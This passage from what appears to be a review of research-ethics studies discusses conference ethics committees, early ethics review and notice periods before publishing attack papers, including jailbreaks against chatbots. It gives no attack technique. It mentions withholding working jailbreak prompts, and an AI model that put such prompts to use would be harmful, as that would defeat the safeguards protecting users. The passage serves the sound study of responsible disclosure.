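| One ethics committee for all four conferences | 4.00 | Separate managements; tight timetables |
| Published summaries of ethics discussions | 3.90 | Extra work; may reveal sensitive details |
| Badge for thorough ethical consideration | 2.45 | No clear criteria; good ethics should be normal |

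With 20 people, one person changing a score from 5 to 1 lowers the average by 0.2, so the order of the middle rows means little. The badge was clearly the least popular. The instruction to ignore feasibility probably raised the other scores, since most objections were about time and organisation.

Supporters of a shared committee pointed out that the four conferences receive the same papers and use many of the same reviewers. Some suggested a compromise in which a joint body sets the principles and each conference decides its own cases. Those principles could settle whether a preprint ends the notice period for an attack paper, at least at those four conferences.

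One junior researcher worried that training reviewers might push them towards a single ethical approach. Short briefings on each conference's current policy had wider support, and would probably be enough to teach reviewers to look for who was notified and when.

### Review before the research begins

Many interviewees told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that they would like a field-wide body to answer questions during a project, because conference committees see only finished studies. One suggestion was to approve study designs in advance, as psychologists sometimes do. But nobody knew who would staff such a body or pay for it.

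Three of the junior researchers in the other study wanted to consult ethics committees early, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the capacity. Two senior members recalled an earlier advice service that had closed because few people used it. The authors who most needed advice may not have realised it, so a voluntary service would probably miss some of them again.

Early review would help most when the experiments themselves could hurt someone, for example by disrupting a live service. It is less useful for deciding which developers to notify, because researchers may not know which products an attack works on until they have tried it. They could still agree in advance to contact every affected developer and wait a set number of days before posting anything. A quick consultation just before the first preprint would be too late to change the experiments, but it would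 still allow time to notify developers and would take less of the committee's time than reviewing every study design.

### What the interviews add, and who is missing

The interviews include some examples of abandoned work, which counts of papers leave out. Several interviewees had dropped ideas on ethical grounds, and one had wanted to replicate sophisticated cyberattacks but saw no acceptable way to do so on a university network. Interviewees also gave reasons that authors leave out of their papers, such as distrust of a company that broke an embargo. The interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and Hantke and colleagues warn against using their numbers to estimate it.

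People who agree to talk about ethics for an hour probably care about it more than their colleagues do. They also have reason to present their conduct favourably, particularly to researchers in the same field. Hantke and colleagues missed mid-career researchers and anyone who had never published at the four conferences, including people whose work those conferences had rejected on ethical grounds.

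For attack papers, the most serious gap in these interviews is the lack of people who publish only at machine learning conferences. Both teams recruited through security research, although Sri Ramulu and colleagues also accepted security work from human-computer interaction conferences. In the other study, five of the 20 people listed machine learning and security among their areas, but they too belonged to the security community.

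arXiv seems to have no comparable interview study of machine learning researchers, though one may exist elsewhere. The interviews by Zhou and colleagues were about preprints. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad, 2020) reports a survey of researchers about the new NeurIPS impact statement.

The nearest comparison is *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers that included questions on publication norms. It asked whether research institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publishing a paper before it comes out. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to agree. Respondents also thought the field should encourage, but not require, researchers to share the various parts of their work. That preference is compatible with withholding a working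 prompt during a notice period. But the survey predates public chatbots, and a general view about sharing research is weak evidence of what someone would do with a new jailbreak and a deadline the following week.
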